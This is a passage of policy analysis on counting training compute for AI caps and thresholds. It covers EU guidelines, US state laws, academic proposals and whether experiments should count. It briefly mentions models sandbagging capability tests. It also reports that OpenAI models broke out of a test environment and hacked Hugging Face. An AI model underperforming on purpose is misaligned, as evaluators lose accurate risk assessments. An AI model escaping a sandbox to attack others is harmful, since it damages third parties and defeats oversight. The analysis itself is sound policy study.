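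The draft also had a test that added together the compute used for the original model and the modification. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using 2.5 × 10^24. The resulting model took 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP in total, which is over the systemic-risk threshold. Under the draft, the second company would have had to assess the risks if it knew, or should have known, the original figure. Under the final rule, the second company isn't the provider, because its modification used slightly less than a third of the original compute. The original developer isn't responsible for the extra training either. The Commission might still intervene, because the one-third line is only indicative, but nobody has to add up the total. A cumulative cap would need a test like the draft's.

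### California's count

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

Developers of frontier models must publish a report when they release a model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. None of these duties limits how much compute a developer may use.

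California's definition is much shorter than the Commission's and doesn't mention synthetic data, merging, distillation or experiments. It also doesn't explain when a modification is material. A developer with a model close to 10^26 would have to guess whether such compute counts. That may be tolerable when the consequence is a published report, but it would be a serious flaw in a law that made training above 10^26 a crime.

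The statute also has a gap when more than one company trains a model. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, but neither company has reached the 10^26 threshold itself, so neither seems to have any duties. A court could decide otherwise, since the statute counts the compute used in the original run.

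An earlier California bill gave fine-tuning its own threshold. According to the California State Assembly's summary, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created another covered model. That rule would have been easier to apply, because a company would have had to measure only its own work. But it would not have added up several smaller modifications, which a cumulative count is supposed to do.

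### Following the whole history

A 2023 proposal would go much further than the European and Californian laws, which don't cap compute. It would limit a model's entire compute graph, a map of every computation that fed into the model and how the results passed from one to the next. Inspectors would supervise training above one threshold, and training above a higher one would be forbidden by default.

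The count would go back to September 2021. It would include the compute used to train any model that the developer started from, any model that might have generated some of the training data, the earlier models that contributed to those, and so on. The Commission's exemptions for teacher models and public synthetic data would no longer apply.

Counting all compute that contributed to a model would make evasion much harder, but it would also catch people who weren't trying to evade the cap. Chatbots have written a lot of the text now on the web. A university that trained a tiny model on recent web pages might have to count the compute used to train every major chatbot whose output could be in those pages, which would put it over almost any cap before it started training.

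The proposal has a safe harbour for such cases. A developer doesn't have to trace the history of a model that starts from random parameters and learns only from data that provably existed before September 2021. The university could use this option, but its model would lack any information from after that date. The proposal leaves open how inspectors would verify the size of a compute graph.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, sets out a similar count in an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*. He counts every computation whose result could have changed the model's output, and traces data back through any models that produced it. He stops tracing where a person has significantly changed the input.

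Aguirre and the Commission both treat human involvement as a reason to stop counting earlier compute. The Commission exempts research that taught people something. Aguirre's rule also applies to data, so if a model drafted a textbook and an expert thoroughly rewrote it, the drafting model's compute might not count toward a model trained on the textbook. It is hard to decide how much rewriting is significant. A company could hire people to make small edits to millions of documents and claim that it no longer had to count the compute used to produce them.

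### Records, unknown histories and double counting

A cumulative count requires records from every stage of a project, perhaps over several years and across several teams. This seems manageable for honest developers. The AI Act assumes that developers plan and allocate their compute before a large run, and the Commission lets them estimate the total from how many chips they used and for how long, without logging each operation. The 30% margin allows for some missing detail.

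Checking the records of a dishonest developer is harder. Inspectors can watch a run while it happens, as they would under MIRI's agreement, but they can't watch one that ended two years ago, and a developer close to the limit would have a reason to discard its records. California's statute touches on part of this problem. When state officials recommend changes to its definitions, they must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. A cumulative cap would probably work best if developers had to register each run as it happened and identify the parameters it started from. It would then need much of the same monitoring as a per-run cap, plus a way to connect the runs.

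Models whose parameters are already public are a bigger problem, because people who download them may not know how much compute went into them. If the original developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens, anyone can roughly estimate it. Otherwise, a company can use the Commission's fallback for the one-third rule to determine whether it is responsible for its modification, but not to find the original model's compute.

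When a model's training history is unknown, the regulator has to assume some figure for the compute already used. If it assumes zero, a company could train a model to just below the limit, publish it anonymously, download it again and continue training with a fresh allowance. If it assumes the model is already at the limit, nobody could legally fine-tune any model that lacks records, including many small and harmless ones. A better option would be for the regulator to publish its own estimates for the largest open models and let developers challenge them with evidence. The list need not be long, since Scher and colleagues counted only 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025.

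The objection about double counting is weaker because a cap applies to each model separately. If ten companies fine-tune the same model, its original training compute belongs in all ten totals, since it contributed to the abilities of all ten models. Adding the totals together would count that compute ten times, but applying the cap doesn't require adding them.

Double counting matters when the same compute enters one model's total twice, which could happen if a developer merged two fine-tuned versions of the same original model. The Commission includes the compute used to train merged parameters but doesn't explain how to count it when the merged models share an original. A compute graph avoids double counting because the original training run appears on it only once.

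## Use compute as a first filter and judge the developer or the capability

A cumulative count can depend on details such as how the law treats teacher models. Some researchers doubt that training compute, however carefully a law defines it, can support rules much stricter than a duty to notify. They would use compute only to pick out models for closer inspection, or would instead judge the developer's size or the model's abilities.

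Most of this work is about reporting and testing duties, since that is what legislators have been considering. Readers have to infer the case against a cap from arguments about these milder laws.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is the best available way to find the models that deserve a regulator's attention. Officials can estimate it before training, and a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing the model's design. A compute threshold is hard to evade because using less compute usually produces a worse model. It also spares small firms, because the compute for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million by Heim and Koessler's estimate.

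Heim and Koessler think training compute may trigger cheap or temporary duties, but costly and final ones should wait for tests of the model itself. They match the severity of a rule to the precision of the measure behind it, and compute is a crude measure of risk. Compute predicts a model's loss, which measures its errors on text or other data. Lower loss tends to bring greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to bring greater risk. Each link is imprecise, and the last depends partly on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

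A cap fails this test because it can't be temporary in the same way. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. Heim and Koessler would also let developers drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. If a cap stops a training run, there is no model to evaluate, so nobody can show that stopping it was a mistake.

Heim and Koessler also hold that stricter rules should, other things equal, have higher thresholds, so that they affect fewer developers. MIRI's agreement instead sets a ban at a low threshold, 10^24 FLOP. The leading models had already used far more training compute than that when Heim and Koessler wrote. MIRI could answer that a high threshold leaves no margin for error if the first model above it might be catastrophic. Heim and Koessler's principle suits harms that a regulator can correct afterwards.

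Their way of counting is simple. They would count only pre-training and ignore experiments and post-training. They give three reasons for leaving out post-training:

- the research linking compute to performance is about pre-training
- fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and rarely more than 14%
- companies fine-tune the same model many times, so recounting each version would be a burden.

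The second reason is weaker than it was. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training at 10% to 20% of a model's total training compute, and that many expected the share to grow. Counting only pre-training can still work for a filter, because a large pre-training run still identifies most of the models worth inspecting, but it would not work for a cap. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP on pre-training alone, a developer could pre-train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and then legally use ten times as much on reinforcement learning.

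Heim and Koessler can tolerate imprecise measurement because the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% error equals about ten weeks of growth, which hardly matters if it means a developer files a report ten weeks early. Their count works less well for combined models, since a model merged from two others has two pre-training runs behind it.

A fixed compute threshold also catches more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Regulators can raise the threshold to reduce their workload, but better training methods are a reason to lower it, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Heim and Koessler discuss both considerations and leave regulators to weigh them.

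### Hooker's objection to fixed limits

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, is more sceptical. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relation between compute and risk changes too quickly for any fixed threshold to stay meaningful.

Hooker's main evidence is the progress of small models. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among those with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which had 176 billion. Hooker attributes such gains to better data, better training techniques, and methods that improve a finished model with little or no further training. A new model design could change the relation between compute and performance again.

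These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute than they look, because most are based on parameter counts. A small model trained on a lot of text can take as much compute as a larger one trained on less. The leaderboard shows that a model's size is a poor guide to its ability, but not how far compute needs fell.

Her example from biology is stronger. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The model xTrimoPGLM used about six times that much, but neither it nor the other models near the threshold seemed clearly more dangerous than earlier ones. A cap at that level would have banned a scientific tool with no evident gain in safety.

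Hooker also complains that laws define FLOP poorly. In a "mixture of experts", each token passes through only some parts of the model, and the laws didn't specify whether to count the training of every part, as she recommends. They also didn't explain how to treat models that developers combine after training, or a model that several companies train in turn. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines have since answered some of these questions, for example by counting the compute used to produce merged parameters, but they still count one model at a time. Five models that pass work to one another could each stay under a limit, even if the system they form is much more capable than any of them.

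Hooker proposes ranking each year's models on a risk index, with compute as one of several measures, and auditing the top 5% to 10% instead of setting a fixed limit. The European Union similarly sets its poverty line at 60% of median income, so the line moves when incomes do. Falling compute needs would matter less because the index would include performance tests. Experiments that never became a released model would presumably stay outside the ranking. A merged model could be ranked on its own results, although its compute score would still require a rule for what to count.

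This is a sensible way to allocate auditors, but it can't define a ban. If developers release 100 models in a year, the top five get audited and the other 95 don't, whether all 100 are harmless or all are dangerous. A developer also can't know before training how its model will rank against others that don't exist yet.

Hooker argues that nobody can predict which abilities appear at which scale, so no threshold has a scientific basis. Scher and colleagues at MIRI see the same uncertainty as a reason to set the limit low. The two sides disagree about which mistake is worse. Hooker is concerned that regulators will waste scarce staff on the wrong models, whereas MIRI fears a mistake that kills everyone.

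### Rules for developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have AI laws apply mostly to particular companies rather than particular models. American law already largely regulates banks and insurers this way, because their products change faster than the firms do. Their illustrative rule would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the last calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

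Such a rule avoids most questions about how to count compute. The $1 billion includes failed experiments, synthetic data and every training run, and nobody has to decide which model each dollar was spent on. A company that merges two of its own models or updates one every week doesn't need to work out whether it has made a new model, because its duties, such as regularly disclosing dangerous abilities, apply to everything it does.

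Ball and Ramakrishnan list the questions that lawmakers would have to answer if they used a compute threshold instead. When a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does all of that use count as training? In the hardest case, which involves automated research, a model above the threshold discovers a much more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. Should the law cover the second model because of where its design came from, and does the answer change if human researchers did half the work? Ball and Ramakrishnan claim only that a legislature would have to settle these questions precisely while the technology kept changing, not that the questions have no answers.

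A developer could also divide its research between subsidiaries so that none of them spends $1 billion. Courts and regulators can already deal with this, for example by treating companies under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms. Joint projects are harder to handle. If two independent companies each spend $600 million on the same model, neither meets the sample definition. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention related entities "acting in concert", but a statute would need to define that phrase and specify which partner is responsible.

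The bigger weakness is that the rule can miss small developers. At MIRI's estimate of about a million dollars per 10^24 FLOP, a company could spend $900 million on a run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP, close to Sacks's figure for the leading models, and stay outside the rule. The gap widens as chips and methods improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys from AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years, and better methods get more out of the same compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, but they argue that the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

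### What the state laws do

Three American states now consider the developer's size, but all three still use a compute test. California's SB 53 applies its heavier duties to developers whose models used more than 10^26 operations in training and whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, drops the cost test. It counts compute as California does and limits the category "large frontier developer" to companies that, with their affiliates,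 had revenue above $500 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes its threshold definitions as "materially identical" to the other two. Large developers in the state must publish and follow a safety framework from January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

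The table applies the states' shared test and the sample spending rule to four imaginary developers.

| Developer | Revenue last year | AI research spending | Largest model | State laws | $1 billion spending rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $20 billion | $3 billion | 3 × 10^26 | Full duties | Covered |
| Large company with smaller models | $20 billion | $3 billion | 9 × 10^25 | No duties | Covered |
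| Well-funded start-up | $50 million | $2 billion | 3 × 10^26 | Basic duties | Covered |
| Small developer | $50 million | $400 million | 2 × 10^26 | Basic duties | Not covered |

The revenue test applies only to developers whose models have already passed 10^26 operations, so the states still have to answer every question about what counts toward that total. It also measures past sales, and a start-up can raise billions and train one of the world's largest models before it sells much. Exempting such a company may be a fair way to spare it paperwork, but exempting it from a ban would be perverse, because low sales don't make a model any safer.

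None of these rules forbids training. ARI, an advocacy group, complains that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. A developer-level law could go much further, and Ball and Ramakrishnan mention licensing and inspecting developers like nuclear power plants as one extreme. But a law that strict would need a standard for refusing permission, and the company's size can't be that standard.

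### Limits on capability

A law could instead prohibit models with certain abilities, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The ban on superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's bill is an example. Such a rule doesn't require anyone to count compute. Experiments matter only if they produce a model with the forbidden ability, a merged model takes the same test as any other, and the limit doesn't loosen when training needs less compute.

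Judging a model by its capabilities requires tests, which are hard to make reliable. Heim and Koessler point out that small changes in a question's wording can change a model's results considerably, and that failing to find an ability doesn't prove its absence. A developer could choose favourable tests or train the model to do badly on them. The model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look. Compulsory tests by outsiders would reduce that problem, but the testers would need access and skills that few governments have.

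Supporters of caps reply that a prohibition has to apply before training, because an inspector can check a training plan but can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. By the time a test finds a forbidden ability, someone may have stolen the parameters, or the company may already be using the model internally. Developer-level rules avoid only part of this problem. Officials may know in advance that a company is spending $3 billion and still not know which training run to stop.

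Testing during training would help, because inspectors could examine saved copies of the model and halt the run when a worrying ability appears. They could still be too late if the ability emerged between two tests, and a half-trained model may seem weaker than it will become. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, so inspectors would have to apply some of those improvements before each test.

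Accurate forecasts would answer the objection better, because a regulator could then forbid a training run based on what it would produce. Forecasting research has made this only slightly more realistic. Loss is fairly predictable, and so are some abilities. Hooker cites work in which coding performance followed a regular pattern across ten orders of magnitude of compute. Other abilities have improved erratically, and many published patterns rest on fewer than 100 models. In 2024, Heim and Koessler judged capability forecasts "highly unreliable" because forecasters disagreed so much. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) is more positive about the recent past, when regulators could roughly predict an advance from the size of the pre-training run. Those predictions depended on scale being the main source of progress, and reinforcement learning and inference scaling have weakened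 that assumption.

A rough forecast is useful for deciding when to test a model, but it is a poor basis for banning a particular run, especially if the developer holds most of the data behind the forecast. If one forecaster gives a planned model a 2% chance of being able to design a pathogen and another gives it 30%, the law would need a way to choose between them and a maximum acceptable probability.

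The same uncertainty makes it hard to justify a cap's exact number, but supporters of a cap only need to be confident that nothing below the limit is catastrophic. They don't have to predict what a run of 10^26 FLOP will produce. That confidence is easier to have if the limit is low, but it could fade as small models become more capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train.

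A compromise would be to forbid training above a compute limit unless the developer first obtained a licence, based on tests of smaller models built with the same methods. The ban would then be reversible, as Heim and Koessler want, but would still apply before the large run. The law would still have to define which compute counts, so that developers knew when they needed a licence.

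## Whether experiments should count

AI companies use several times as much compute for experiments and other research as for the final runs that produce their released models. A cap of a given size would therefore be far stricter if it counted all of this compute than if it counted only final runs. MIRI's agreement limits each experiment separately, and the European Commission leaves out research that only produced knowledge, so neither adds up the compute a developer uses across its experiments.

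### What experiments contribute

Small trial models that a developer later deletes help the finished model only by leading engineers to a better design. That design can be reused in later models, so the trials may add more to the developer's future ability than to any one product.

A hyperparameter search is more closely tied to a particular model, because the best settings are used to train it. The hard case is a search among full-size models. Suppose a developer trains 20 models with different settings, using 9 × 10^23 FLOP for each, and releases the best. Training that model took 9 × 10^23 FLOP, but the whole search took 1.8 × 10^25. The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that is later rejected, and a regulator could count the 19 rejected models for the same reason. But picking the best of 20 models probably improves the result much less than training one model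 with 20 times the compute, so counting all 19 in full would overstate what they added.

Full-scale runs sometimes fail, and how much of their training ends up in the finished model depends on what the developer keeps. Suppose a run goes wrong at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the developer goes back to a copy saved at 4 × 10^23 and trains it with another 5 × 10^23. The finished model has received 9 × 10^23 FLOP of training, although the developer used 1.1 × 10^24 in total. If the developer had started again from random weights, the failed run would have contributed no training to the finished model, though the developer would still have learned what to avoid.

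Some research produces only knowledge, which can help every developer who reads the results even if it never helps a model the researchers release.

Whether experiments should count depends on what the cap is for. If the aim is to prevent models above a certain size, experiments can be left out of the final model's total, as long as each trial model stays within the cap. If the aim is also to slow the search for better training methods, experiments matter, but adding them to each model's total is a clumsy way to limit them because one experiment can help many models. If a developer uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP on experiments and then trains five models, adding the full amount to each would put all five over a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Dividing it equally would add 10^24 FLOP to each, but the developer could cut that to 10^23 by training 50 models instead.

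### How much compute goes to research

The best figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on research compute with the estimated cost of their final runs. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

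The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. An earlier estimate by Epoch put OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024.

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu used the models released in a window one quarter later than the spending period, since a company pays for a model's development before releasing it. They estimated the FLOP in each final run, including post-training, and converted it into dollars using the speed of the chips, a range of utilisation rates and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values to see how much the uncertainty affected the result.

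The estimate for MiniMax depends heavily on its Hailuo models. Hailuo 02 may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train, and without the Hailuo family, final runs' share at the company falls to about 12%. The main text and the appendix also give different utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning. Even with a large error, though, final runs would still be in the minority at all three companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar ratio for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

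These are shares of spending, but a cap counts operations. Research may get fewer operations from each dollar, because chips sit idle between runs and while engineers fix errors. The table shows what a total count would mean for a final run of 10^24 FLOP if research used its chips as efficiently as the final run, and if it used them half as efficiently.

| Company | Final runs' share of spending | Total FLOP, equal efficiency | Total FLOP, research half as efficient |
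|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 1.04 × 10^25 | 5.7 × 10^24 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 8.1 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 4.4 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 |

If a cap of 10^24 FLOP covered experiments as well as the final training run, a developer with OpenAI's spending pattern would have to shrink its final run to about 10^23 FLOP, assuming equal efficiency. A regulator who wanted to count everything would probably need to raise the cap several times over, and no single multiple would suit every company.

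Besides experiments, the rest of the spending also includes generating synthetic data, which the Commission already counts if the data is private, and training models that the companies never released. Nobody outside the companies knows how large each part is.

A total count would also favour imitators. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier can skip many experiments by learning from the leaders' publications or training on their models' outputs. The evidence is weak, since MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's share doesn't. If they are right, though, a total count could stop the company that did the research from training a model while allowing a competitor that copied it to train the same one.

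### A paper with tens of thousands of runs

A Google DeepMind paper shows how differently the counting rules treat the same work. In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) studied how to choose the learning rate as models get larger. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to a model's parameters. They wanted to find good settings on small models and reuse them on large ones, where a search would take too much compute.

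For one paper, researchers trained tens of thousands of language models in 14 sizes, using three optimisers (methods for adjusting a model to reduce its errors) and four parameterisations (rules for how a model's starting values and learning rates change with its size). They found that settings could carry over from small models to large ones under every parameterisation. The work produced knowledge about training but no commercial model.

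No single run was large. The biggest model had 26.8 billion parameters and processed about 6.55 billion tokens, so training it took about 6 × (26.8 × 10^9) × (6.55 × 10^9) = 1.05 × 10^21 FLOP. A few runs with smaller models and more data may have taken about twice that.

The pseudonymous blogger 152334H, in *Calculating the Cost of a Google Deepmind Paper*, estimates that the runs took 5.42 × 10^24 FLOP in total, which would cost about $13 million in rented chips. Two of the sweeps, in which the researchers tried many settings in turn, each took more than 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP by this estimate.

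Under MIRI's agreement, the larger of those two sweeps could be legal or illegal depending on what an inspector treats as one run.

| What counts as one run | FLOP per run | Result under MIRI's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Each trained model | 1.05 × 10^21 at most | Legal without a report |
| Each of 36 combinations of optimiser, parameterisation and learning-rate rule | about 3.8 × 10^22 on average | Legal with approval |
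| The whole sweep | 1.35 × 10^24 | Banned |

Even the last row depends on a guess. The paper doesn't give the number of learning rates that the researchers tried for each model, so 152334H looked at the graphs and assumed 15. With ten, the sweep would take about 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP and would be legal even as a single run. The blogger warns that mistakes in the estimate could change the results by orders of magnitude. DeepMind would have better records, but it would still need to know which runs to add together. (MIRI's separate restrictions on research might forbid the project whatever its size.)

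A cumulative count gives a different answer because it assigns compute to a finished model, and this project had none. If Google later used the paper's advice to train a product, the Commission would probably exempt the experiments, since people had learned the lesson and applied it. But software chose some of the settings. According to the paper's appendix, as quoted by 152334H, an automatic search ran 800 trials for each pairing of optimiser and parameterisation. If Google copied the settings it found directly into a product's training code, the exemption might not apply.

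Counting all research that influenced a model would make the cap unworkable in this case. The paper is public, so any developer can follow its advice. Any developer that did so would have to add 5.42 × 10^24 FLOP to its total, and would exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP before starting to train. A cap that counted research this broadly would at least have to exempt published research by others.

### Whether less compute for experiments would slow progress

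The case for limiting experiments assumes that researchers need a lot of compute to find better methods. Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, tested this assumption in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their predecessors. For each one, he added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware.

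About half of the innovations would have fit under a cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and about half would have been possible on eight H100s. The experiments behind the transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, 1/250 of the amount at which MIRI's agreement requires a report. Nine of the 36 needed hardly any operations, in some cases because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training a whole model. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

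This conclusion supports MIRI's view that a treaty must restrict research directly, but there are reasons to treat it with care, which Barnett acknowledges. Published papers leave out failed experiments, and the first paper on a method often doesn't test it at large scale. Both omissions make innovation appear to need less compute than it did. On the other hand, researchers with little compute would probably have used it more carefully, and some of the innovations over the limit might still have been developed in a form that needed less compute.

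He also counts every innovation equally. Strict caps would have made little difference if most of the gains came from the half of the innovations that needed less compute, but they might have slowed progress greatly if most came from the other half. He proposes measuring how much compute each innovation saved, but doesn't do so in the study.

The compute used per innovation has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year if we exclude innovations that needed hardly any. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028. A cap at that level, which looked harmless in Barnett's historical sample, could then stop about half of such projects if it counted all of a project's experiments together.

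Economists have studied the same question using company spending. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether AI companies can replace research compute with more or better researchers. Their data consist of 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They measure the elasticity of substitution, which shows how strongly companies change their mix of compute and staff when relative prices change. A value above 1 means that one can largely replace the other, while a value near 0 means that each is of little use without more of the other.

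The first model gives an elasticity of 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that compute and labor are good substitutes. The second model assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. The price of these experiments has risen faster than wages, yet the companies spent a larger share of their budgets on them. This gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero. It means that researchers can't make progress without more large experiments.

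The same data therefore support opposite answers, depending on whether small experiments are informative about large models. Whitfill and Wu don't know which answer is right. They also had no figures for research compute, so they relied on a press report about OpenAI and assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training each year. In Wu's later study with Denain, research and other development at OpenAI used about nine times as much compute as final training runs. The two studies may define "training" differently, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the earlier result.

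In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute "mixed". They write that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, but that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models and may get better at it. The group includes researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, who presumably know how their companies use compute.

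AI systems that do research might also make up for scarce experiments by thinking harder about each one. *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well such systems choose experiments. When the testers made Anthropic's Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while it waited for results, total cost rose by 53% and the model used its experimental compute about 1.38 times as efficiently. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement.

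A training cap that excluded experiments could speed up the search for better methods at the permitted size, even if the need for large experiments limits progress today. In the second of Whitfill and Wu's models, progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its final runs. If a law froze final runs at 10^24 FLOP but didn't count experiments, the company could keep buying chips and run more experiments of about that size every year. With 10^27 FLOP a year for research, it could run a thousand full-size experiments.

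### Drawing the line by purpose

Many rules would be easier to write if regulators could separate experiments from training for release. OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 shows why this is difficult. In July, its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might be dangerously good at hacking.

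OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models "intended for deployment". The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training to study how the models behaved, check the safeguards and gather evidence of alignment (that a model does what its developers intend) before the large run went ahead. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), citing the company, also reports that smaller runs continued.

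Those smaller runs were safety research, but they were also preparation for a larger run, since OpenAI would use their results to decide whether to proceed. An inspector applying an exemption for experiments could defend either label. "Intended for deployment" is no easier to apply, because a company might train a model as an experiment, find that it works well and then decide to release it.

The distinction became less clear at the end of the month. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. This made sense for a pause about security, in which the protections around a run mattered more than its purpose. OpenAI was applying the rule to itself, so it didn't need the precise definition that a company facing criminal penalties would need.

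The Commission's test is safer because it depends on whether a later model inherits parameters or private data from an experiment, not on what the developer intended. A regulator can't know in advance what later models will inherit, so it could record the compute behind every model the developer keeps and stop tracking a model only after an inspector confirms its deletion.

### Exclusions, allowances and hardware limits

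A cap could exclude experiments from the final model's total. This would be easy to administer and would not affect most university research. Each trial model would still have to stay under the cap. But a rich developer could run as many trials as it liked, so exclusion works best if the cap is meant only to prevent large models, or if another rule controls research.

Another option is to give each developer a separate research allowance. Barnett describes a limit on the operations that a developer or researcher may use in a set period, for example 10^21 FLOP a month, renewed monthly or after an audit. Chips could count the operations, or a central cloud service could ration them. Nobody would have to decide which model each experiment helped, because the limit would apply to the developer's total.

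The right size for an allowance is very uncertain. At 10^21 FLOP a month, training the largest model in the DeepMind paper would take slightly more than a month's allowance, and the whole project would take about 450 years. A developer that trained one model a year at 10^24 FLOP and kept OpenAI's spending pattern would need around 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP a year for everything else, nearly 800 times the stricter allowance. Barnett's results suggest that an allowance would have to be close to the strict end of this range to block many of the older innovations, though a looser one might block the newer ones, which need more compute.

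A law that sets an allowance also has to define research. If the allowance covers all of a company's operations, as Barnett's version does, answering customers' questions would quickly use it up. If it covers only training, a company could use unlimited compute to run AI systems that design experiments and interpret the results. If safety work were exempt, regulators would again have to judge the purpose of an experiment. A company could also place experiments with a subsidiary or a friendly university, so the law would need rules for related companies, as developer-level regulation does.

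A limit on total hardware avoids most of these definitions. A small laboratory with eight H100s can use them for anything, and an inspector only has to count chips. The limit also restricts the development of innovations that need many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a method of spreading training across chips, took hardly any FLOP to develop but used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. A limit of eight H100s would have prevented that work, even though a monthly FLOP allowance would have permitted it.

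Hardware limits are also looser in how much compute they permit. At 50% utilisation and 16-bit precision, eight H100s perform about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, ten times what an allowance of 10^21 FLOP a month would permit. Hardware limits also don't suit companies that need thousands of chips to serve customers. MIRI's agreement lets such companies keep their chips in monitored facilities, but inspectors must still decide which work is permitted. Large developers would therefore need a hardware limit combined with either an exclusion or an allowance.

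Whether a cap should count experiments depends mainly on whether useful experiments must get larger as final training runs do. If they must, limiting research compute with an allowance would slow progress in methods and could keep the cap effective for longer. If small experiments are enough, an allowance would mostly burden researchers, and a government that wanted to slow progress would have to restrict the research itself, as MIRI proposes.

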